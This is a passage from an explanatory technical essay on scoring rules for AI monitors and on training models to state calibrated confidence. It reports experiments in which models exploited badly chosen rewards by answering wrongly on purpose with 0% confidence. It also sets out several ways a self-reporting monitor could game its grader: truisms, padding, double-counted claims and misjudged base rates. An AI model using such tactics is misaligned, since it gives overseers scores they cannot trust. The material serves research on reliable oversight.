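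The monitor that outputs 50% or 0% flags more innocent sessions than the one that outputs 64% or 5.3%, but it never misses a bad one. The Brier score ranks it slightly lower and the log score ranks it higher. Foster and Hart prove that the split into calibration and sorting holds for every proper rule, and that a forecaster whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other bounded proper rule. Proper rules can still disagree about which forecaster sorts better, and Foster and Hart construct two calibrated forecasters that different rules rank in opposite orders. Someone who needs to clear most sessions without reading them would presumably prefer the monitor that never misses, so choosing a rule partly means deciding which mistakes matter.

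Better sorting usually takes more work, such as reading the full log instead of the agent's summary. McCarthy's 1956 paper considered how to pay a weatherman, who could run experiments at his own expense, so that he would run the ones his client would have chosen. McCarthy summarised the answer as selling the weatherman the business and making a fair side bet with him about the weather. A proper rule alone guarantees only that extra evidence never makes the expected score worse. If a developer also deducts points for a monitor's computing time, an improvement of 0.065 might be less than the deduction for reading the log. Multiplying the score by a large enough constant before the deduction would make the reading worthwhile, and the rule would still be proper.

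### When the overseer chooses the claim

In all of these examples, someone else chose what had to be predicted. The forecaster had to say whether it would rain, and the monitors had to say whether each of the same 100 sessions was bad. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others. A monitor that writes its own report can choose which claims to make, so it can improve its score by choosing easy ones, much as a forecaster could by choosing to predict rain in a desert.

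A claim given an honest probability *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), whatever the claim is about. If a monitor attaches an honest 98% to "Some actions may warrant attention", its expected score is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Report C's honest 70% has an expected score of 0.21, about ten times as bad. Even with an honest 95%, its expected score would be 0.0475, worse than the vague report's.

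Requiring falsifiable claims doesn't solve this. "The agent ran at least one command" is a definite event that anyone can check, and at an honest probability of 99.9% it has an expected score of 0.001. A claim that is probably false can also score well. "The agent deleted the entire repository", at an honest probability of 1%, has an expected score of about 0.01. Expected Brier scores are best for claims that the monitor is nearly certain are true or false, and worst for claims near 50%, although those may be the ones on which a reader most needs help.

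An honest forecaster's expected score follows a U-shaped curve that is highest at probabilities of 0 and 1. A monitor can move towards either end by learning more about the same event or by switching to a claim it is already more sure about. Reading the log until it is certain whether the claim in report C is true improves its expected score by 0.21, while switching to "Some actions may warrant attention" improves it by 0.19 without opening the log.

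Letting the monitor choose how many claims to make causes a further problem. If the grader averages the Brier scores in a report, the monitor can dilute a risky claim with safe ones. Report C alone averages 0.21, but report C with nine 98% truisms averages about 0.04. If the grader adds up the scores instead, every claim makes the total worse and an empty report is best. The grader might then reward each claim with 0.25 minus its Brier score. An honest claim at probability *p* would earn (*p* − 0.5)² on average, which is zero at 50%, 0.04 for report C and 0.23 for each truism, so the monitor would do best by writing as many truisms as it can. For a fixed list of events, subtracting the score from 0.25 would not change the probabilities the monitor should report. But when the monitor also chooses the number of claims, the subtraction changes the best report from an empty one to one padded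 with truisms.

None of these scores gives the monitor a reason to misstate a probability. But a monitor can honestly report a 98% probability that "some actions may warrant attention", and the reader learns nothing from it. Asking fixed questions would keep the monitor on the subject. If the monitor chooses its own claims, the score has to depend on how easy each claim was, for example by comparing the stated probability with the claim's base rate.

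## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers can use a proper scoring rule as a training reward by scoring the confidence a model states and reinforcing the answers that score well. This takes more care than scoring a weather forecaster, who can't affect the rain, because a language model that states its confidence in its own answer also chooses the answer. It can make a forecast of 0% come true by deliberately answering wrongly.

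### Paying for correctness and honesty together

The usual training reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores any confidence that the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence *q*, and pay it

*z* − (*z* − *q*)²,

where *z* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual reward and the second is the Brier score. A correct answer at 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, while a wrong one earns −0.49.

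If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the previous section's formula for the expected Brier score gives an expected reward of

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

A model that honestly states its probability of being right (*q* = *p*) has an expected reward of *p*². This is 0.16 for an answer with a 40% chance of being right and 0.49 for one with a 70% chance, so finding a better answer increases the expected reward. Honesty does too, because claiming certainty about the 70% answer would lower the expected reward to 0.40.

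The Brier penalty alone would give the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. An answer given with an honest 70% confidence would score −0.21 on average, while a nonsense answer given with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and score 0. Adding the reward for correctness fixes this, because the nonsense answer still scores 0 but any honest attempt with some chance of success scores above 0 on average.

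A log penalty brings the problem back. If the model earns 1 for a correct answer plus the log score of its stated confidence, an answer honestly given 40% confidence scores 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average. Deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence scores 0, which is better whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving the log penalty a smaller weight lowers that threshold but can't remove it. When the chance *p* of being right is very small, the correctness term adds *p* on average, while the unweighted log penalty subtracts about *p* × (1 + ln(1/*p*)). Because ln(1/*p*) grows without limit as *p* shrinks, the penalty eventually exceeds the correctness term at any fixed positive weight. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper rule avoids the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

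Their own reward is exactly twice the average of the confidence-target grades in the previous section. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence corresponds to staying silent at every target, which always scores 0.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in two separate experiments. The first used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers supplied eight paragraphs per question and left out one, both or neither of the two needed to answer it, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. In both, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score.

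Calibration error here is the average gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence. An error of 0.10 means the two differ by 10 percentage points on average.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
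| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness only, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

When rewarded only for correctness, the model got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would produce the same figures. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. A second model, trained only to predict whether the first was right, did nearly as well, but using it meant running both models.

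The benefit shrank on unfamiliar tasks. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 when correctness was the only reward. An error of 0.21 is still large, equivalent to stating 80% confidence and being right 59% of the time. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to do the same analysis reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to just 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty still had an error of only 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

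Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the method on other mathematics tests and found a larger drop in accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.22 and accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. In theory, the Brier term does not reward lower accuracy, so the drop presumably comes from the training process.

Their own version also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning. It penalises that confidence when the answer is wrong, and penalises any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and further reduced the calibration error, to 0.18 on Qwen2.5-7B. But the combined reward is no longer proper. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right maximises its expected reward by stating about 58%. Some of the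 improvement may therefore come from lowering an overconfident model's stated confidence, which would harm calibration once the model was no longer overconfident.

### Scoring every possible number at once

In reinforcement learning, the model writes one confidence and learns from the reward for that number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the probabilities that the model gives to all the numbers it could have written. After the words "Confidence:", a language model assigns a probability *q*ᵢ to each whole number *i* from 0 to 100. With *y* as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training minimises

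Σ *q*ᵢ(*y* − *i*/100)².

This formula gives the average Brier score of the numbers the model might write. The score is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest its true chance of being right, such as 67 for a chance of two in three. Because the formula scores only the model's confidence in an answer it has already given, it doesn't reward the model for answering wrongly.

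Li and colleagues trained three open models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and four other datasets. The average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B, and only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. The gains also varied by dataset. Llama's error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, but only from 0.15 to 0.14 on questions that require unstated reasoning steps.

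Monitors that answer fixed questions can use a similar shortcut. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) present a model for routing court documents that outputs probabilities over a list of options and writes no text. When the right option is known, they train the model directly on a proper scoring rule, which has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the noise of sampled rewards.

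### Rewards that models exploited

Damani and colleagues predicted that a badly chosen reward would encourage deliberate errors, and Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that it does. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards on several sets of questions. The table gives the model's accuracy on medium-difficulty questions from three of those sets, along with the expected reward for an honest answer that has a 40% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0 under every reward in the table.

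| Reward | Expected reward, honest 40% answer | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| Brier penalty only | −0.24 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log penalty only | −0.67 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness, log penalty | −0.27 | 69.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Correctness, doubled Brier penalty | −0.08 | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% |
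| Correctness, log penalty with weight 0.19 | 0.27 | 74.3% | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Correctness, Brier penalty | 0.16 | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.09 | 74.6% | 22.6% | 40.0% |

With either penalty alone, the model stopped answering correctly altogether. Doubling the Brier penalty made the model lose 16% of its correct answers to easy HotpotQA questions and 54% of those to hard ones. This fits the incentive, because a deliberate error earns more under this reward only when the chance of being right is below 50%. Some models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. An overseer trained this way could satisfy its reward by accusing an agent of something it clearly hadn't done and giving the accusation a probability of 0%.

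The incentive did not always lead to the exploit. The doubled penalty made almost no difference on BigMath, even on hard problems that the model got right only about a third of the time. A developer who tested this reward only on BigMath would have thought it safe.

Tan and colleagues derive a simple test for whether a proper reward is safe. At 0% stated confidence, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. For an honest model, the gain from a slightly better chance of being right is the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers at its stated confidence. That difference grows with confidence, so if it isn't negative at 0%, it isn't negative at any higher confidence.

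Damani's reward barely passes the test, because both answers earn 0. With the doubled penalty, the correct answer earns −1 and the test fails. The log penalty fails at any weight, but at a weight of 0.19 it rewards deliberate errors only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%, and the model showed no sign of exploiting this. Restricting the stated confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5% removes the remaining incentive.

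The hybrid averages Kalai and colleagues' grades over all targets on their original scale, where a correct answer always earns 1. It passes the test, but accuracy on DeepMath was far lower than with a reward for correctness alone. One possible reason is that the hybrid gives very little reward for attempting hard questions. When a model states 20% confidence and has a 20% chance of being correct, its expected reward is only 0.02, compared with 0.04 under Damani's reward and 0.20 for correctness alone. Passing the test means the model has no reason to fail on purpose, but the remaining incentive to try may be too weak for training to pick up. On this evidence, correctness minus an undoubled Brier penalty is the safest choice, with the lightly weighted log penalty close behind. The models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might find exploits more reliably.

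### How confident activation oracles are

The released activation oracles were not trained to state calibrated confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp studied confidence in four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, using the secret-word task, which has exact answers. Each oracle answered 6,000 prompts about models that had learned to hide one of 20 words. In one example the secret was "blue", and the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct answer and a wrong one. Another oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although it was right on only 22% of the prompts.

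The researchers compared the written number with four other sources of confidence. One of these, agreement, was the share of 20 sampled answers that gave the most common word. In the "blue" example, agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. The last column of the table shows the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

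| Source of confidence | Calibration error across the four oracles | Chance of ranking a correct answer higher |
|---|---|---|
| Number written by the oracle | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Choice among the 20 possible words | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

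Agreement among sampled answers was the most dependable source of confidence estimates for free-text answers. Other methods beat it on particular oracles but did much worse on others. Adjusting how varied the samples were improved it further and took only five secret words with known answers. Its main disadvantage is that it requires 20 answers for every question.

The fourth row suggests why the written number fails. When the oracle had to choose among five labels, it almost always gave "very high" the highest probability, whether or not its answer was correct. But that probability was higher when the answer was correct, so the oracle's output probabilities contained information about its reliability that the written number lost. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) looks for similar information in the activations of models that grade other models. It fits a linear regression with a Brier score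 loss to predict whether each verdict is right.

Choosing from a list worked best, and on Qwen3-8B it also raised accuracy from 41% to 65%, since free-text answers were often generic words like "secret" or "password". But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective has no such list. The researchers did not train an oracle to state its confidence, so their result doesn't show whether a reward like Damani's would make the stated confidence useful.

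### What ranking measures leave out

Many monitors give each session a suspicion score, and researchers often summarise the scores by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen bad session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks sessions, not whether its scores are accurate as probabilities. Suppose 20 of 100 sessions are bad, and a monitor gives each bad session 99% and each innocent one 98%. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its Brier score is 0.77, far worse than the 0.16 it would get by giving every session 20%.

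In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six general-purpose models to flag harmful content and found all of them overconfident. Gemma-2-9B's confidence still helped identify its errors. Sending the least confident half of its answers to a person would leave an error rate of 8.4% on the rest, compared with 17.3% overall. But its calibration error was 0.17, about what it would have been if the model had claimed certainty every time.

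Hu reduced the calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 by dividing the log-odds of every score by a constant, one for each model. For the most overconfident model the constant was 9, which turns a stated 99.99% into about 74%. The correction didn't change the order of the items or any decision to flag, so AUROC would not have shown the problem or the improvement. Conversely, the best-calibrated detector of false statements in *HalluScan* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.527, barely above chance.

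A correction like Hu's depends on the base rate. About half of Hu's items were harmful, so a 74% score there means odds of nearly 3 to 1. If the same evidence appeared in Zhang's public sessions, where 1.8% contained severe overselling, the calibrated probability would be only about 5%.

AUROC also averages over every alarm threshold, while an operator has to choose one, usually one with few false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read an agent's activations after the agent had received a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would obey. But with its threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

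Part of this discrepancy comes from how Gao counted. Gao calculated AUROC over individual attempts but applied the false-alarm limit to groups of ten attempts at the same task, so an operator who reviews whole tasks has to use a stricter threshold. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an innocent task has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one. In another of Gao's tests, a training change lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of cases caught at a 10% false-alarm limit from 78% to 81%.

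Setting a threshold on a monitor's scores gives an operator usable alarms but does not calibrate the scores. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a language model to rate suspicion from 0 to 10 and, because calibrating the ratings proved difficult, picks the cut-off that gives 5% false alarms on a validation set. A reader can tell from a rating of 7 which side of the cut-off a session falls on, but not how likely the session is to be bad.

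Other tests ignore a monitor's confidence and count only its errors, so a flag at 51% confidence counts the same as one at 99%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one response that contained misconduct and one that didn't, and recorded how often each model missed misconduct or raised a false alarm. Because half the responses are bad, the results can overstate how reliable alarms would be when misconduct is rarer. A monitor that missed 10% of the bad responses and flagged 10% of the good ones would be right in 90% of its alarms on this benchmark. In 10,000 sessions of which 1.8% were bad, it would raise 162 correct alarms and 982 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms would be right.

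These error rates also don't measure whether the monitor identifies the right problem. A monitor that flags the session with the edited test gets full credit even if the reason it gives is a harmless command. In one version of the evaluation, the models had to quote evidence for each accusation. This reduced misses for explicit safety violations but sharply increased false alarms, apparently because the models overinterpreted suspicious-looking text. Requiring specifics without checking them can therefore make a monitor worse.

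### Confidence in a claim the overseer has chosen

The training methods in this section all give the model a question to answer. Damani's model could not answer a HotpotQA question with a truism, because the grader compared its answer with a reference. A monitor that writes its own report can choose truisms, and the reward for correctness, which stops a model from being wrong on purpose, then makes them more attractive. A claim with an honestly stated probability *p* of being true earns *p*² on average, so "Some actions may warrant attention" at 98% earns 0.96, while report C's 70% claim about the expected value earns 0.49. The vague report's advantage is therefore 0.47, compared with 0.19 under the Brier score alone.

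## Rewards that pay more for specific claims

A grader can remove the vague report's advantage by paying a monitor only for what it adds to a claim's base rate. Let *b* be the base rate among comparable sessions, and let *q* be the probability that the monitor states. The monitor earns

log(*q*/*b*) if the claim is true, and log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *b*)) if it is false.

This equals the log score for *q* minus the log score for *b*. The monitor can't affect the second part, so on any given claim it still does best by stating its honest probability. If it just repeats the base rate, it earns 0 whatever happens. If its honest probability is *p*, its expected score is

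*p* log(*p*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the monitor's belief from the base rate. It is 0 when the two are equal and positive otherwise.

### What a truism earns

Suppose agents change an expected value in 2% of comparable sessions. With natural logarithms, report C's 70% scores log(0.7/0.02) = 3.56 if the claim is right and log(0.3/0.98) = −1.18 if it is wrong, so its expected score is 2.13. Exaggerating to 95% would lower that to 1.81. The claim "Some actions may warrant attention" scores exactly 0 if its base rate is 98% and the monitor states 98%. Even if the base rate were 95% and the monitor had good reason to be 98% sure, the expected score would be only 0.01.

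The next table compares four claims, using hypothetical base rates.

| Claim | Honest probability | Base rate | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected score against the base rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the entire repository | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| Some actions may warrant attention | 98% | 95% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The agent changed at least one line in a test file | 85% | 30% | 0.13 | 0.65 |
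| The agent changed the expected value (report C) | 70% | 2% | 0.21 | 2.13 |

The two scores rank the claims in opposite orders. Report C also scores about three times as high as the easier claim about a changed line, which scored higher than Report C under a confidence target of 0.75.

In *A Bayesian Metric for Evaluating Machine Learning Algorithms*, Hope and Korb (2004) proposed this score for programs that sort cases into classes. It corrects a 1952 score by the statistician I. J. Good, which equals 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Good's score gives 0 for saying 50%, which makes sense only for events that happen half the time. Hope and Korb imagine an expert who does no work and tells every patient that there is a 90% chance they don't have a disease that 10% of people carry. Good's score gives this expert an average of 0.531 per patient, while theirs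 gives 0.

A negative average means a forecaster is worse than the base rate. In one experiment, Hope and Korb trained four programs on only 50 examples of a difficult kind of data. Three of the four averaged between −0.13 and −0.28, so a user would have done better predicting from the class frequencies alone. These tests involved classifiers, and applying the score to an overseer's report is an illustration from standard theory.

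The score would also change the incentives of an explainer like the NLA. A penalty for false claims can push such an explainer from details towards themes, but under this score both are worth including. With the same base rates as before, 1 in 1,000 for a detail and 1 in 20 for a theme, a detail stated at 24% confidence scores 1.11 on average and a theme stated at 64% scores 1.28, if those confidences match how often the claims are true. The same detail stated at 99%, as NLAs in effect state all of theirs, scores −1.84 on average. To benefit, an explainer would need to estimate how reliable its details are, and the confidence that activation oracles write down is a poor guide to that.

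### Corrections that break honesty

Some ways of adjusting for the base rate make the score improper. Kononenko and Bratko (1991), in *Information-Based Evaluation Criterion for Classifier's Performance*, also wanted to stop an uninformed classifier from doing well just because one class was common. When a monitor states a probability *q* above the base rate *b*, their score is log(*q*/*b*) if the claim is true and −log(*q*/*b*) if it is false. A monitor that is 70% confident then has an expected score of (0.7 − 0.3) × log(*q*/*b*), which keeps rising until *q* reaches 100%. Hope and Korb object to this symmetry because a prediction made with certainty can deserve only a finite reward if it comes true, but should get an infinite penalty if it fails.

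Dividing by the base rate's score is also risky. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on prediction tournaments, warns that rescaled "skill scores" can become improper. Suppose a grader divides the monitor's Brier score on each claim by the Brier score that a forecast of 2% would have received. If the event doesn't happen, the grader divides by 0.0004, which greatly magnifies the monitor's penalty. A monitor that is 70% confident the event will happen would do best by stating a probability of about 0.1%. The paper also notes that a bonus for exceeding a threshold score is generally improper, so a developer should make any reward proportional to the score.

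Deducting a fixed amount for each claim is safe and probably necessary. An honest monitor's expected score against the base rate is never negative, so it gains by reporting every claim on which it knows even slightly more than the base rate. About 176 truisms scoring 0.012 each would match report C. A deduction of 0.1 per claim removes the gain from those truisms and still leaves report C with 2.03. The deduction doesn't depend on the stated probability, so it gives the monitor no reason to misstate that probability.

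The penalty won't stop a monitor from getting credit twice for the same information. "The agent changed the expected value" and "The agent edited a number in a test" could both score well, though a reader who believes the first learns almost nothing from the second. To prevent this, the grader would have to score the second claim against its base rate among sessions where the first is true, which is nearly 100%.

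### Who sets the base rate

The monitor can't set *b* itself, since it could call any claim rare. But it can also exploit a grader's honest mistakes. Suppose agents change expected values in 20% of the sessions that reach the monitor, but the grader thinks the figure is 2%. A monitor that knows the true figure can state 20% every time, without reading anything, and get an expected score of 0.30 per claim. Overestimates can be exploited too. If the true rate is 2% and the grader uses 20%, stating 2% every time gives an expected score of 0.15. Training would push a monitor towards whatever claims the grader has misjudged most, so errors that look small on average could have a large effect.

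Hope and Korb mostly avoid this problem because they have a fixed list of classes and can count how often each occurs. They note that someone could also set the base rate subjectively. A monitor that writes its own claims will often write one that nobody has counted before. The grader could check the same claim against other sessions, but if the claim's true rate is 2%, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no examples. A base rate of 0 would make the reward infinite. Hope and Korb prevent this by starting each count at one half, which would give a base rate of about 0.5% here. Report C would then earn 4.95 if true, instead of the 3.56 it should earn.

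The choice of comparison sessions matters at least as much. Almost no other session contains a file called `test_total.py`, so any claim that mentions the file looks extremely rare, even though the reader already knows which files the project contains. A fairer base rate would come from sessions with the same kind of task, or from a model given the task but not the agent's actions. That model shouldn't be given the monitor's stated probability either, because an estimate of *b* that depends on *q* could make the score improper.

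### Surprising claims that don't matter

Even a perfect base rate measures only how surprising a claim is. "The agent ran its first command at 14:03:07" would be true of about 1 session in 86,400 if start times were spread evenly over the day. A monitor that reads the time off the log and is practically certain of it scores about 11.4, more than five times its expected score from report C. The claim is specific, true and easy to check, but has no bearing on whether the agent cheated. Rewards for detail already led models to pad their answers with true but irrelevant facts, and this score would highly reward the most obscure ones.

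The grader must therefore judge relevance separately. It could multiply each claim's score by a weight for how much the claim matters to the reader. The score for a given claim stays proper as long as the weight doesn't depend on the stated probability or on whether the claim turns out true. Doubling the weight only when misconduct is found, for example, would encourage the monitor to exaggerate. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula gives no credit for irrelevant detail, because it ties each guess to a specific question. With either approach, someone must decide in advance what the reader wants to know.

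### Paying for the work behind a precise report

A monitor may also need a reason to gather evidence. Neyman, George Noarov and Matthew Weinberg studied which proper scoring rules give the strongest reason. In their model, an expert has to state the probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and today the expert can flip the coin as often as she likes at a cost of *c* per flip. After *n* flips with *k* heads, her honest probability is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An expert who never flips and says 50% is also being honest, so using a proper rule doesn't by itself ensure that she gathers evidence.

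To compare rules fairly, they put them on the same scale. An expert who says 50% earns 0, and one who knows the bias exactly earns 1 on average. Let *G*(*x*) be an honest expert's expected score when her probability is *x*, which is the curve behind the rule, and let *G*″(*x*) measure how sharply that curve bends. After *n* flips of a coin with bias *x*, one more flip improves her expected score by about

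*x*(1 − *x*)*G*″(*x*)/(2*n*²).

She stops when this falls below *c*, so she makes about √(*x*(1 − *x*)*G*″(*x*)/(2*c*)) flips. Her typical error is proportional to 1/√*n*, and averaging it over all possible biases gives the incentivization index,

∫₀¹ (*x*(1 − *x*)/*G*″(*x*))^(1/4) d*x*.

A lower index means a smaller average error. The index is 0.253 for the best possible rule, 0.260 for the log score and 0.279 for the Brier score. The log score is therefore within 3% of the best, and the Brier score's errors are about 7% larger than the log score's. The proof applies as the cost of a flip approaches zero, but simulations gave similar results at higher costs. By the same formula, flips must become 16 times cheaper to halve the error.

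The averages don't show a difference between the log and Brier scores that matters for rare misconduct. When flips take little effort, an expert paid by the log score makes about the same number of flips whatever the coin's bias. Under the Brier score, she flips a coin with a 2% chance of heads only 28% as many times as a fair one. The Brier score does better if the aim is to avoid very large errors and small ones hardly matter, because it directs more of her effort to coins whose chance of heads is near 50%.

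In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) consider a simpler choice, in which the forecaster either does the work or doesn't. Among proper rules with scores between 0 and 1, they look for the one under which doing the work raises the expected score the most. For a single event, the best rule's score depends on whether the forecast is above or below the base rate, but not on how far. Suppose the base rate is 50% and reading the log will move a monitor's forecast to either 40% or 60%. Reading the log raises the monitor's expected score by 0.1 under the best rule, but by only 0.01 under the Brier score.

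The rule in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) penalises forecasts that gave the actual outcome a lower probability than its base rate. For yes-or-no events, it is the same rule on a different scale. Its weakness is that a monitor that is 60% confident scores as well by reporting 99% as by reporting 60%. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this and barely weakens the incentive.

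Their rule also needs the base rate. They prove that an error of *ε* in the base rate reduces the incentive by at most 3*ε*, which is reassuring for events with base rates near 50%. But for an event with a base rate of 2%, the incentive is at most 0.02. If the grader's estimate is off by one percentage point, the bound allows a loss of 0.03, so it doesn't guarantee that any incentive remains.

Li and colleagues' more surprising result is that, for reports with several parts, scoring only the part the reporter chooses can reward effort more than averaging the scores for every part. Suppose a teacher wants students to review each other's work carefully against 20 criteria. Each criterion has a base rate of 50%, and careful reading has a 5% chance of settling each one. If the teacher averages the scores for all 20, reading raises the average by only 0.025, because the student still knows nothing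 about most criteria. If the student picks one criterion and the teacher scores only that, reading raises the expected score by 0.32. This suits an overseer that chooses its own claims, and the grader has only one claim to check. But an overseer trained this way would have no reason to mention a second fault.

This rule rewards spotting rare faults more than common ones, though less strongly than the score against the base rate does. A reviewer that is 70% sure of a fault gains 0.35 if 2% of submissions have it and 0.25 if 40% do. No claim about a fault can gain more than 0.5, however rare the fault. As a result, the 85% claim that the agent changed some line in a test file gains more (0.39) than report C (0.35), which reverses their order in the table. A developer who wants monitors to risk the more specific claim would have to use the unbounded score or ask about the expected value directly.

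### Making a doubtful claim less specific

Under the scores described so far, an overseer can keep a doubtful claim and give it a low probability. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, instead make the claim vaguer until it is reliable enough to state without a probability. They had Llama-3-8B answer each question 100 times and grouped answers with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they added the most similar groups step by step. At each step, GPT-4o wrote a claim that covered the answers included so far and excluded the others. For the birthplace of a performer called Pepi Litman, the claims went from "Kyiv" to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

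To decide how specific each claim should be, they used half of the questions, whose answers they knew, to find the share of the 100 answers that a claim must cover for the error rate to stay below a chosen level. A statistical test guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the error rate on new questions of the same kind will also stay below that level. For each new question, the method uses the most specific claim that covers the required share.

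As expected, accuracy rose steadily as the claims covered more of the sampled answers on SimpleQA, a set of short, deliberately hard factual questions. Accuracy stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, but the chosen error levels ran from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest setting guaranteed only 45% accuracy. The trade-off curve had the same shape on 4,289 easier questions that people had typed into Google. Just asking Llama to be less specific worked worse. Llama tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", and it was too vague for low targets and not vague enough for high ones.

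The accuracy on this curve isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy, because Jiang and colleagues told their grader not to penalise generality. It accepts "Something" when the right answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. They report that their small model became more accurate than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of SimpleQA right, but GPT-4o had to give the actual answer. When they trained a model to do the rewriting, some of its high-confidence claims were truisms. For example, it turned "Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals" into a statement that the number was "a positive integer". If this grade were used as a training reward, it would favour such claims. The method limits them only because it always picks the most specific claim that meets the target.

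Later work applies the idea to long answers, where deleting every doubtful claim would remove too much information. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) gives the example of Google's Bard, which wrongly said the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and still informative. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) sets the level of detail separately for each claim an AI agent makes. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to drop its least certain details until the answer reaches a requested level of factuality. At the highest level, 23.6% of its answers contained only verified facts, compared with none from the other methods tested.

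A monitor's less specific claim is useful when the reader will act on the broader fact anyway. "The agent changed a test file" may be enough to make someone open the file. But making the claim less specific leaves out the monitor's best guess about what changed, which report C would have included with a probability of 70%.

### Evidence that supports only a range

A monitor that has read only the agent's summary may have no good reason to choose 60% over 50% or 70%. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, argue that this situation is common and that ordinary scoring rules can't handle it because they require a single number. The result is falsely precise, and a reader who sees "60%" can't tell whether it rests on a thorough investigation or on very little. Rewarding specific claims could make this worse, since the monitor would also have to put exact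 probabilities on details it can barely assess.

Singh and colleagues prove that if a monitor reports a range, such as 50% to 70%, no fixed rule for scoring that range can be strictly proper. They call a rule proper if the honest range scores at least as well as any other report under every probability in that range. Such a rule has to give every report the same score, which makes it useless.

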